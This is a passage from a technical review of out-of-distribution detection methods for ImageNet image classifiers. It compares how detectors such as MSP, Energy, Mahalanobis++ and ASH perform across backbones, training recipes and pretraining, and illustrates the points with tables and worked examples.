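| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the four detectors are within about four points of each other. On ImageNet-R, ViM's rejection rate for correctly classified images is 27 points higher than MSP's. Because these images were classified correctly, classifier errors do not explain the whole effect. This gap is stronger evidence for sensitivity to style than the disappearance of the gains on ImageNet-OOD.

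Another experiment tried to compare new styles and new classes at equal distances from ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its closest ImageNet-1K photograph, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance and fitted a line to the groups' AUROC:

AUROC = α + β × distance

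The intercept α was higher for ImageNet-R than for ImageNet-OOD. With Energy, α's 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP. However, the result depends on the distance measure, and a network trained on photographs may not place a change of style and a change of object on the same scale.

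Yang and colleagues also give the example of an ostrich photograph. A ResNet-50 recognised the bird with nearly 100% confidence, and zooming in lowered this only to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph scored higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images with every detector tried. Afterwards, it scored higher than 95.3% of them with MSP, 83.7% with Energy and about 61% with ViM and ReAct. This is only one picture, but the result fits how the scores are computed, since Energy, ViM and ReAct depend on the overall level of the logits and MSP does not.

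### Detectors on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no classes. Yang and colleagues argue that no image is ID for such a network, so a detector should score all images alike and have an AUROC of about 50%. They tested seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s, treating ImageNet-1K photographs as ID.

The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 50%, as expected. Blurred photographs scored lower than ordinary ones, which gave an AUROC above 50%. Noisy photographs scored higher, and artistic images tended to as well. Untrained versions of DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50 gave similar results, except for ViM on DenseNet.

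The test is a useful check on the dataset. A random network still responds to simple image properties, such as contrast and fine detail, and ImageNet-OOD is hard to distinguish from ImageNet-1K on those properties, as intended.

The test is weaker as a criticism of detectors. ViM fits its space of normal features to the training images, so it has some information about what ID images look like even with a random network. Untrained networks also tend to make artistic images look more familiar than photographs, while trained ones make them look less familiar. The bias of untrained networks therefore can't explain the earlier inverted rankings on ImageNet-R, which must come from something the networks learned.

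### How much style and class each matter

Yang and colleagues conclude that modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite result by grading images instead of sorting them into ID and OOD. They object to a sharp boundary because new classes differ from known ones by degrees.

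Long and colleagues used CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared feature space. They wrote captions that combined ImageNet-21K labels with descriptions of style, then learned a rotation that puts the label in one half of the features and the style in the other. Applying the rotation to images gives two distances from ImageNet-1K, one for content and one for style. They divided each distance into eight levels and tested eight detectors on the resulting groups with a ResNet-50.

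The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. A larger change of style (covariate shift) had a much smaller effect and usually made new classes slightly harder to detect. MSP gained 5.6 points per level of semantic shift and lost 2.0 per level of covariate shift.

Real photographs in ImageNet-21K differ little in style, so Long and colleagues generated images of the same classes in 51 styles, including stained glass and paper cut-outs. The table shows the average change in AUROC per level on these images.

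| Detector | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ASH | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| KNN | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +2.7 | +2.9 |

A strong change of style now makes images easier to reject, especially for the two feature-based detectors. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that MSP is less sensitive to style than most other detectors.

Most of the disagreement is about the size of the shifts. A tattoo of a dog is a large change of style, while a food processor is a small change of class from a microwave. Long and colleagues compared small changes of style with changes of class that ranged from near-duplicates of ID classes to very distant classes. Neither study has a common unit for the two kinds of shift, so the claim that detectors respond "more" to one of them holds only for the images tested.

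The grading has two weaknesses. CLIP does not fully separate content from style, since the style half alone identifies the correct ImageNet-1K class 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The lowest semantic level also includes images that no detector should reject because they nearly match ID classes. These images lower the starting point and make the 40-point rise look larger.

Other researchers have tried to design tests that separate the two shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent, with a separate detection task for each. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes ImageNet-FS-X, which divides the classes of sets such as ImageNet-R into ID and OOD. A detector must then distinguish drawings of known objects from drawings of unknown ones,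 which it cannot do by style alone.

### Local cues and simplicity bias

A network might react to texture or style because it has learned to rely on small, easy details. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) call this preference simplicity bias and blame it for failures on near-OOD images. Their method, OCO, divides an image's features into several slots, classifies each slot separately and checks whether the resulting combination of classes occurred in training. It then uses separate scores for images with a single class, a familiar combination and an unfamiliar combination.

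On ImageNet-200, 54.9% of the ID images had a familiar combination, while 67.9% of the far-OOD images from iNaturalist had an unfamiliar one. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K classes, OCO beat the strongest competing method, OODD, by 2.1 points of AUROC. The lead grew to 3.5 points when images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and a newer ImageNet test set also counted as ID. The larger lead is consistent with OCO relying less on style, but it does not show that simplicity bias caused the original errors. The tests used SSB-hard and NINCO for near-OOD, not ImageNet-OOD.

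An example from Dai and colleagues also shows that the definition of OOD can determine whether a result counts as a success. They present an image of a dog beside a shark in the ocean as an anomaly and count it as a success that OCO lowers the network's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8%. Under the rule that one known object is enough, however, the image is ID because it shows a dog, and a detector should accept it.

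### New-class detection and failure detection

Which images a detector should accept depends on its purpose. In new-class detection, which can be used to find photographs of new objects to add to the training set, the detector should accept every image of a known class, including those that the classifier gets wrong. In failure detection, which is used to stop wrong predictions, it should accept only correctly classified images and reject both new classes and misclassified ID images.

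On ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit scores 0.7 points higher than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points lower at failure detection (84.1% against 86.9% AUROC). This looks odd because a good detector should reject the OOD images under either goal. Yang and colleagues explained the discrepancy by dividing the ID images into correctly and incorrectly classified ones.

| Pair of images (the first should score higher) | MSP | MaxLogit |
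|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID, OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified ID, OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly classified ID, misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% |

MaxLogit is no better than MSP at separating correctly classified images from new classes. Its advantage in detecting new classes comes from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images, such as a dog assigned to the wrong breed. Those higher scores help new-class detection because the dog belongs to a known class, but they hurt failure detection, which should reject the misclassified image.

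The two overall results are weighted averages of the rows. If a is the classifier's accuracy and A(x, y) is the probability that x scores above y, then

AUROC for new classes = a × A(correct, OOD) + (1 − a) × A(wrong, OOD)

With an accuracy of 76%, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. For failure detection, let w be the share of misclassified ID images among all those that the detector should reject:

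AUROC for failures = w × A(correct, wrong) + (1 − w) × A(correct, OOD)

Of the 50,000 ID images, 12,000 are misclassified. These make up 27% of the set formed by combining them with the 31,807 ImageNet-OOD images, so w is 27%. The formula then gives 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for MaxLogit, close to the measured averages.

MSP was the best of the nine detectors at failure detection in all five comparisons by Yang and colleagues. They regard MaxLogit's behaviour as the opposite of what safety requires. That criticism is fair if the aim is to prevent errors, but the behaviour is not a defect if the aim is to find new classes.

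### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither a cleaner test set nor a better score can repair these detectors, because the underlying classifier learned only to tell known classes apart. Logit-based detectors measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

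A network's confidence does not always show whether an object belongs to a known class. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show objects from several known classes, so low confidence on them is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based detectors was about 60%. Confidence can also be high for unknown objects. For example, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

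Detectors that use a model's features can fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To test how well features separate ID images from ImageNet-OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both groups. A real detector could not do this because it has no examples of the unknown classes. Even so, the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on four backbones trained on ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector. That claim is too strong, because the classifier was linear and feature-based detectors such as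 Mahalanobis and KNN can draw curved boundaries.

They also found that many feature directions make detection worse. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD hurt detection on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the OOD images will be.

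A model of the training images themselves may seem like a way out. Bayes' rule shows what is still missing:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

Even a perfect model of the ID images gives only p(x | ID), while the best score for detection also depends on where the OOD data are. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model centred on 0 fits the ID data exactly, and its density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left fits the ID data badly but raises the AUROC towards 92.1%, because points further to the right then always score lower. If the OOD data had mean −2, this shifted model would have an AUROC near 7.9%.

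Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real features from a ResNet-50 when they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. The fit to the ID features steadily worsened, while AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

Training on examples of unfamiliar images gives a network some of the information it lacks, but only about images like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of outside images. It improved detection on most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

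The argument shows that these detectors are not guaranteed to work, and why one detector is rarely the best on every test set. The detectors can still be useful, because a score can be informative even if it doesn't directly measure whether an image belongs to a new class. MSP, for example, has an average AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues also accept that broader pretraining reduces the problem, because training on more kinds of object tends to teach a network more distinctions. Among the 54 networks on which they tested MSP, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. Their pretraining data had probably included the ImageNet-OOD classes. Yang and colleagues tested 13 networks with no pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K, so the near-tie they found between MSP and the newer detectors may not hold for backbones with broader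 training.

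## Why some detectors prefer unfamiliar images without any filtering

Some detectors prefer unfamiliar images even when, unlike in ImageNet-O, nobody chose those images to fool a classifier, and the known objects appear in ordinary photographs rather than in unusual styles such as sketches. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a clear example, testing 18 detectors on seven backbones with the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with some transformer design features, trained only on ImageNet-1K.

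| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 79.4% | 86.5% | 95.4% | 83.6% | 90.9% |
| MSP | 75.5% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 74.4% | 83.1% |
| MaxLogit | 72.9% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
| Energy | 65.6% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
| GradNorm | 46.4% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 15.9% |

On Textures, Energy does no better than a random score, and GradNorm ranks images backwards, placing a random texture above a random ID photograph 88% of the time. Energy also does worse on the three far-OOD sets (52.6% on average) than on the two near-OOD sets (64.8%). GEN does better on the far sets (90.0%) than on the near ones (83.0%), as is usual.

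GEN separates the images well on the same network, so the images themselves are not the cause. Known objects hidden in the OOD photographs also contribute little. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ID object in only 2.5% of the clear cases they inspected from iNaturalist, where Energy trails GEN by almost 40 points.

### What Energy reads and the softmax ignores

GEN and Energy start from the same 1,000 logits. GEN converts them into softmax probabilities and measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, much as entropy does. It therefore ignores the logits' overall level, which Energy depends on.

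An invented example with three classes shows how this can mislead Energy.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (8, 0, 0) | 0.999 | 8 | 8.00 |
| OOD | (8, 7, 7) | 0.58 | 8 | 8.55 |

MSP ranks the two images correctly, MaxLogit gives them the same score, and Energy scores the OOD image higher. The OOD image's logits are (1, 0, 0) with 7 added to each. Without the added 7, its MSP would be the same, but its Energy would be 1.55, and Energy would also rank the images correctly.

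Small logits matter more with 1,000 classes because there are so many of them. Suppose an ID photograph has a logit of 8 for its own class and 0 for the other 999, while a texture has a logit of 4 for each of 100 classes and 0 for the other 900. The photograph has the higher MSP (0.75 against 0.01) and MaxLogit (8 against 4), but the texture has the higher Energy (8.76 against 8.29).

The results for ConvNeXt-B fit this explanation, since MSP beats MaxLogit and MaxLogit beats Energy on all five test sets. It may also explain why Energy does worst on the far-OOD sets, since a texture could weakly resemble many classes at once, while a doughnut mainly raises the logit for "bagel". Shin and Kim report AUROCs rather than logits, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for their network. In CLIP, OOD images do have higher average logits than ID images for the classes below the top one.

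Energy works well on other networks, such as the standard ResNet-50, where it beats MSP on far-OOD images. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 networks on the same five test sets and found almost the same average FPR95 for MSP (52.7%) and Energy (53.0%). These averages hide failures on individual networks. On a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP had an FPR95 of 61.4% and Energy had 90.9%, close to the chance level of 95%.

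### Label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix

Modern training recipes may produce logits of this kind. Label smoothing, for example, limits how far the correct logit should rise above the others. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing with strength ε and K classes lowers this target to 1 − ε + ε/K and gives every other class ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit leads the others by

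log(0.9001 / 0.0001) = 9.1

Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

This limit also narrows the range of Energy. Take an ID image that fits the smoothed targets exactly, with all its other logits at a level a. Its Energy is a + log(K/ε), or a + 9.21. An image that leaves the network completely undecided, with all 1,000 logits at a, has an Energy of a + log K, or a + 6.91. The difference is

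log(K/ε) − log K = log(1/ε) = 2.3

whatever the number of classes. A lead of 20, which the loss without smoothing would still reward, would make the difference 13.1. After label smoothing, a modest rise in an OOD image's lesser logits is therefore enough to reverse the order. Real networks don't fit their targets exactly, so these numbers describe an ideal case.

MixUp and CutMix have a related effect. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. According to *On Mixup Regularization* (2020), MixUp's change to the labels acts as a form of label smoothing.

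The best evidence on training recipes comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training, using 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. MaxLogit's FPR95 is 30.6% with standard training, 57.7% with MixUp and 70.9% with CutMix. Both methods also make the distributions of top logits for ID and OOD images narrower and increase their overlap. The software library torchvision has a newer recipe that includes label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix, and it nearly eliminates the margin between ID and OOD images. Torchvision's developers trained the ConvNeXt-B in the opening example with a variant of this recipe.

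The architecture stays the same, so this is strong evidence that the training recipe affects the scores. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of Energy's failure, because the figures are for MaxLogit and show more overlap rather than an inverted ranking. The torchvision recipe also changes several things at once, so its result does not isolate the effect of label smoothing.

Older results are mixed. Vaze and colleagues found that label smoothing raised the AUROC of MaxLogit by 4.6 points on TinyImageNet. *CutMix* (2019) reports that, on CIFAR-100, MixUp made a baseline detector much worse but CutMix improved it. On ImageNet-O, *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) lists an AUPR of 16.96% for a standard ResNet-50, 16.30% with MixUp and 15.85% with CutMix. All three are within a point of chance, as expected for images selected to fool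 a ResNet-50, so they are weak evidence about the recipes.

The best training method also depends on the detector. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares several ways of training a ResNet-50. MSP and KNN did best on a network trained by distillation, in which it learned to imitate other networks. GradNorm beat ViM when the network was trained on noisy images but lost to it when the network was trained with AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image changes.

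Müller and Hein tested two ResNet-50s that show how large this effect can be. One was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets.

| Detector | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | Contrastive ResNet-50, 78.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| MaxLogit | 75.8% | 48.4% |
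| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| GEN | 65.4% | 53.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Energy performs at chance on the first network and fairly well on the second, while the reverse is true of the Mahalanobis distance. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain either failure. All four logit-based detectors perform worse on the more accurate network.

### Black, white and grey images

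Mahalanobis fails for a different reason, which is easiest to see on images with no content. NINCO includes 17 pass-or-fail unit tests, each with 400 synthetic images, such as plain colours or noise.

On a ConvNeXt, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM and Mahalanobis accept every plain black, white and grey image. This happens both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. MSP accepts none of these images, and neither does a cosine score, which measures the angle between an image's features and the nearest class mean:

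Cosine(x) = maxₖ (h · μₖ) / (‖h‖ ‖μₖ‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes length from the score, so doubling every feature does not change the cosine.

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, while the cosine score failed several on only seven. But Mahalanobis rejected all the black, white and grey images on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the network with the best mean FPR95 on NINCO.

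### Why short features can look familiar

Plain images contain little variation, so they often produce weak activations and a short feature vector. In the extreme case, all the features are zero, and the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

minₖ Mₖ = minₖ μₖᵀ C⁻¹ μₖ

For an image with all-zero features, this is the distance from the origin to the nearest class mean. The average squared distance of a training image from its own class mean equals the number of features, because C is computed from those same deviations. ConvNeXt-B has 1,024 features, so the average is 1,024. If one class mean lay at a squared distance of 700 from the origin, for example, the detector would rate an image with all-zero features as more familiar than a typical training photograph.

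ViM has a similar weakness, because a short feature vector has only a short residual and so gets only a small penalty.

Müller and Hein found that feature length also matters for photographs. On SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector rated images with shorter features as more in-distribution, whether they were ID or OOD. Many NINCO images had fairly short features, so the detector accepted them. Lengthening the OOD features improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

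Vaze and colleagues considered short features useful because they tend to produce small logits, and MaxLogit scores an object as more likely to be unknown when its largest logit is small. Short features can also cause the Mahalanobis detector to classify the object as ID. OOD features are not always shorter than ID features, so neither effect is certain on a new backbone.

The length of feature vectors can even make a detector tend to rate ordinary photographs of unfamiliar classes as more familiar than images of the classes it was trained on. With a ResNet-18, Shin and Kim measured an AUROC of 37.5% for Mahalanobis on the plant photographs of iNaturalist. Scaling every feature vector to length one, as Mahalanobis++ does, raised this to 90.3%.

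### What Mahalanobis++ changes

Mahalanobis++ scales the features of both training and test images, then uses the scaled features to compute the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance.

Removing the differences in length also makes the features fit the method's assumptions better. The Mahalanobis distance treats every class as a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix. In such a cloud with many dimensions, all the feature vectors of a class should have nearly the same length. On SwinV2-B, the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes, so the shared matrix overestimates the spread of some classes and underestimates that of others.

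Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance deviates from the shared matrix. Scaling reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B. The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected were also spread more evenly, across 728 classes instead of 634.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean FPR95, 44 networks, five test sets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Mean FPR95, 44 networks, NINCO | 53.8% | 42.9% |
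| FPR95, SwinV2-B, NINCO | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Failed unit tests, ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Failed unit tests, SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Failed unit tests, vision transformer with CLIP pretraining | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Scaling improved the average over the five test sets on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a combination of augmentation and regularisation. On the base-size version, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Its feature lengths already roughly match the Gaussian model's predictions, and its class variances deviate by only 0.05 before and after scaling. Scaling therefore has little to correct on this network and may discard useful information.

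The same change helps the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its mean FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. But on the more accurate of the two ResNet-50s above, it raises FPR95 from 62.5% to 70.4%.

Mahalanobis++ is also not the best choice for every near-OOD task. With the standard ResNet-50, Shin and Kim found that it raised Mahalanobis's near-OOD AUROC from 55.4% to 74.7%, slightly below MSP's 76.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant had the lowest FPR95 for six of eight backbones on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but the leads over the next-best detectors were small.

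### Activation shaping beyond ResNet-50

Activation-shaping methods such as ReAct, DICE and ASH do well on the standard ResNet-50 but often fail on newer networks. The table gives their average far-OOD AUROC in Shin and Kim's tests, with MSP and Energy for comparison. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, and MaxViT-T combines convolutions with a transformer.

| Backbone | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH |
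|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0% | 79.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 51.6% |
| Swin-T | 86.3% | 81.3% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 44.6% |
| MaxViT-T | 86.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 73.7% | 42.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.3% | 52.6% | 82.4% | 43.5% | 66.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suspected that such detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers developed them on those networks. But ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional, so the type of network does not fully explain the failures.

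Part of the problem comes from Energy, the score these methods usually compute after reshaping the features or weights. If Energy does badly on a network, the reshaping first has to make up for that. ReAct does this on ConvNeXt-B, where it scores 30 points higher than Energy. But on ViT-B/16, ASH scores 27 points lower than Energy, so the reshaping itself makes detection worse there.

One explanation is the sign of the features. A ResNet-50's last features are averages of values that cannot be negative, so a feature near zero means the network detected little of the corresponding pattern. Transformers and ConvNeXt normalise their last features, which leaves many of them negative. A strongly negative feature can carry as much information as a strongly positive one, but a method that keeps only the largest values discards that information.

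ASH-B can fail even more directly. It sets all but the largest features to zero, then replaces each kept feature with the sum of all the original features divided by the number kept. Three invented feature vectors illustrate this, with two of four features kept.

| Original features | Sum | After ASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, −2, −2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, −3, −3) | −2 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) |

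The first vector, typical of a ResNet, keeps its two strongest features. In the second, the positive and negative values cancel out, leaving nothing. In the third, the strongest features become negative, so they count against the classes they should support. This could invert the ranking, although the arithmetic alone does not show how much of the measured loss it causes.

Training also matters. Müller and Hein tested ASH-S, another version of the method, and found a mean FPR95 of 90.7% over their 44 networks. On the contrastive ResNet-50 it had 40.6%, the best result of all the detectors they tried on that network, but on the other ResNet-50 it had 80.3%. Both networks have non-negative features, so the sign of the features cannot explain this difference.

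Reversing a detector's score can correct an inverted ranking on one test set but make the ranking worse on another. On ConvNeXt-B, reversing DICE's score would raise its AUROC from 11.5% to 88.5% on iNaturalist but lower it from 75.5% to 24.5% on Textures. To decide whether to reverse the score, one would have to know what the unfamiliar images look like.

Shin and Kim instead add a second score, called PLUS. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. For each class, they select the 16 directions most active on its training images. PLUS scales the features to length one, then measures a Mahalanobis distance from the image to its predicted class in those directions. They standardise both scores and add them, with a weight of 1 for the original and 0.5 for PLUS.

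This improved the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven backbones. The choice of directions matters, because 16 random directions gave essentially no gain over Mahalanobis++ alone. But PLUS only partly fixes a score that performs very poorly. On ConvNeXt-B, it raised the far-OOD AUROC of Energy from 52.6% to 77.3%, while GEN reached 90.0% without PLUS.

### How to tell the causes apart

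A ranking can look inverted because of how researchers selected the images, how the score is computed from the logits, or how large the feature norms are. Three comparisons help separate these causes.

1. **Test on unfiltered images.** If the detector ranks OpenImage-O correctly but fails on ImageNet-O, as MSP does on ResNet-50d, the selection of images is the likely cause. The ID images should be ordinary photographs in both tests, so that an unfamiliar style does not affect the result.
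2. **Change the score on the same backbone.** If MSP or GEN works where Energy fails, the problem lies in how Energy reads the logits. If Mahalanobis++ works where Mahalanobis fails, feature length is the likely cause.
3. **Change the backbone under the same score.** If Energy fails on one network and works on another, the score can work in principle, and the difference must come from the architecture or the training.

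Testing a new score on unfiltered images first avoids confusion, because a score can appear to solve the problem on a filtered set, as Mahalanobis does on ImageNet-O.

The third comparison is clearest when only the training changes. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a Swin-T usually changes both the architecture and the training recipe, so a difference in results could come from either. Comparing two ResNet-50s trained differently isolates the effect of training, and the 56 ResNet-50s in *One Model, Many Behaviors* allow the same test for individual parts of a recipe.

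## What larger pretraining has changed

In pretraining, a network learns from a larger collection of images before it learns the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Pretraining has lowered error rates on the hard test sets by more than any new detector has. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same 21 detectors on eight backbones. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K with EVA02-L, the backbone with the lowest average FPR95 on the earlier test sets. Each entry is the best result from any detector for that test set and metric.

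| Test set | FPR95, ResNet-50 | FPR95, EVA02-L | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 18.0% | 79.5% | 95.8% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% | 78.3% | 92.7% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| iNaturalist (far-OOD) | 31.4% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 99.8% |

EVA02-L accepts almost none of the iNaturalist plants, but it still accepts about one in six NINCO images and one in three SSB-hard images.

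The SSB-hard result understates the progress, because its photographs contain ID objects and a network is penalised for recognising them. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example from another contaminated test set, a photograph of a desert road that is empty except for a pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class. A pretrained vision transformer recognised the pole and accepted the image as ID, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50, the weaker network, recognised nothing and was credited with rejecting the image. On the cleaned sample of SSB-hard, EVA02-L's best FPR95 is 24.0%.

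The two networks in the table differ in more than their pretraining. EVA02-L is a transformer with 305 million parameters, twelve times as many as the ResNet-50. It also went through two rounds of pretraining, first learning to predict hidden parts of images without labels and then learning to classify the ImageNet-21K photographs. Comparing networks of the same design, with and without pretraining, gives a better idea of what pretraining contributes.

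### A better backbone or a better detector

Shin and Kim added their PLUS score to 18 existing detectors to measure how much a new detector can improve results when the backbone stays fixed. The three main backbones come from OpenOOD v1.5 and were trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The table gives near-OOD AUROC averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Backbone | MSP | Best existing detector | Best combination with PLUS |
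|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 78.2% (ASH) | 81.3% (ASH) |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 80.1% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 81.5% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| Swin-T | 76.8% | 79.7% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 81.6% (GEN) |

PLUS raises the best result by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and the total improvement from MSP to the best combination is 4.8 to 8.0 points. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, replacing the ResNet-50 with EVA02-L raises the best AUROC, averaged over the same two test sets, by 12.3 points, from 82.4% to 94.7%. The two studies use differently trained ResNet-50s, so their starting levels are not comparable, but the sizes of the gains can be roughly compared.

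The average gain from PLUS is larger, at 4.8 points on the ResNet-50 and about 6.5 on each of the two transformers, but it includes detectors that suit the backbone badly. On Swin-T, for example, PLUS lifts ASH from 46.5% to 70.8%, which is still 6 points below plain MSP. A new method's average gain over many baselines is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves on the best detector for a given network.

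PLUS seems to add information that the existing detectors lack. Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tried six strong existing detectors in place of PLUS, one at a time. On the ResNet-50, these raised AUROC by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 for PLUS. Fitting PLUS to Swin-T took less than ten minutes on one graphics card, and it adds at most 0.2% to the usual time per image. However, it slightly worsens detection on some far-OOD images. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, half of the 18 detectors got worse on Textures when PLUS was added, by up to 1.8 points.

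A new detector can help more when the old one fails on a particular network. In the tests by Müller and Hein, Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 on NINCO by an average of 11 points compared with the Mahalanobis distance. It is also the best of the 21 detectors for EVA02-L on NINCO and ImageNet-O. The results for PLUS on the three main backbones don't show how much it would help a network with EVA02-L's pretraining, where there is less error left to remove.

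### Why pretraining helps

Bitterwolf and colleagues found two reasons why pretraining helps on NINCO. First, pretrained networks usually classify the known classes more accurately, and MSP's mean FPR95 tends to fall as accuracy rises. Second, pretraining produces features that better separate known from unknown classes, which especially helps feature-based detectors.

The second effect appears when each network uses its best detector. The link with accuracy then disappears among the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Their accuracies range from 77.7% to 85.1%, but their mean FPR95 stays between 53.7% and 64.1%. All nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K have lower rates, from 27.5% to 53.2%. One of them, BiT-m, reaches 40.7% with ViM even though its accuracy is only 82.3%.

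Seven of the designs appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. In each table cell, the first number is for the network trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the second is for the pretrained one.

| Backbone | Accuracy | NINCO FPR95, MSP | NINCO FPR95, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 81.1% → 86.0% | 69.5% → 51.9% | 57.1% → 27.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% → 86.3% | 69.9% → 51.1% | 60.0% → 37.4% |
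| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4% → 86.3% | 64.7% → 47.2% | 58.6% → 40.5% |
| BiT | 78.0% → 82.3% | 78.8% → 67.8% | 64.1% → 40.7% |
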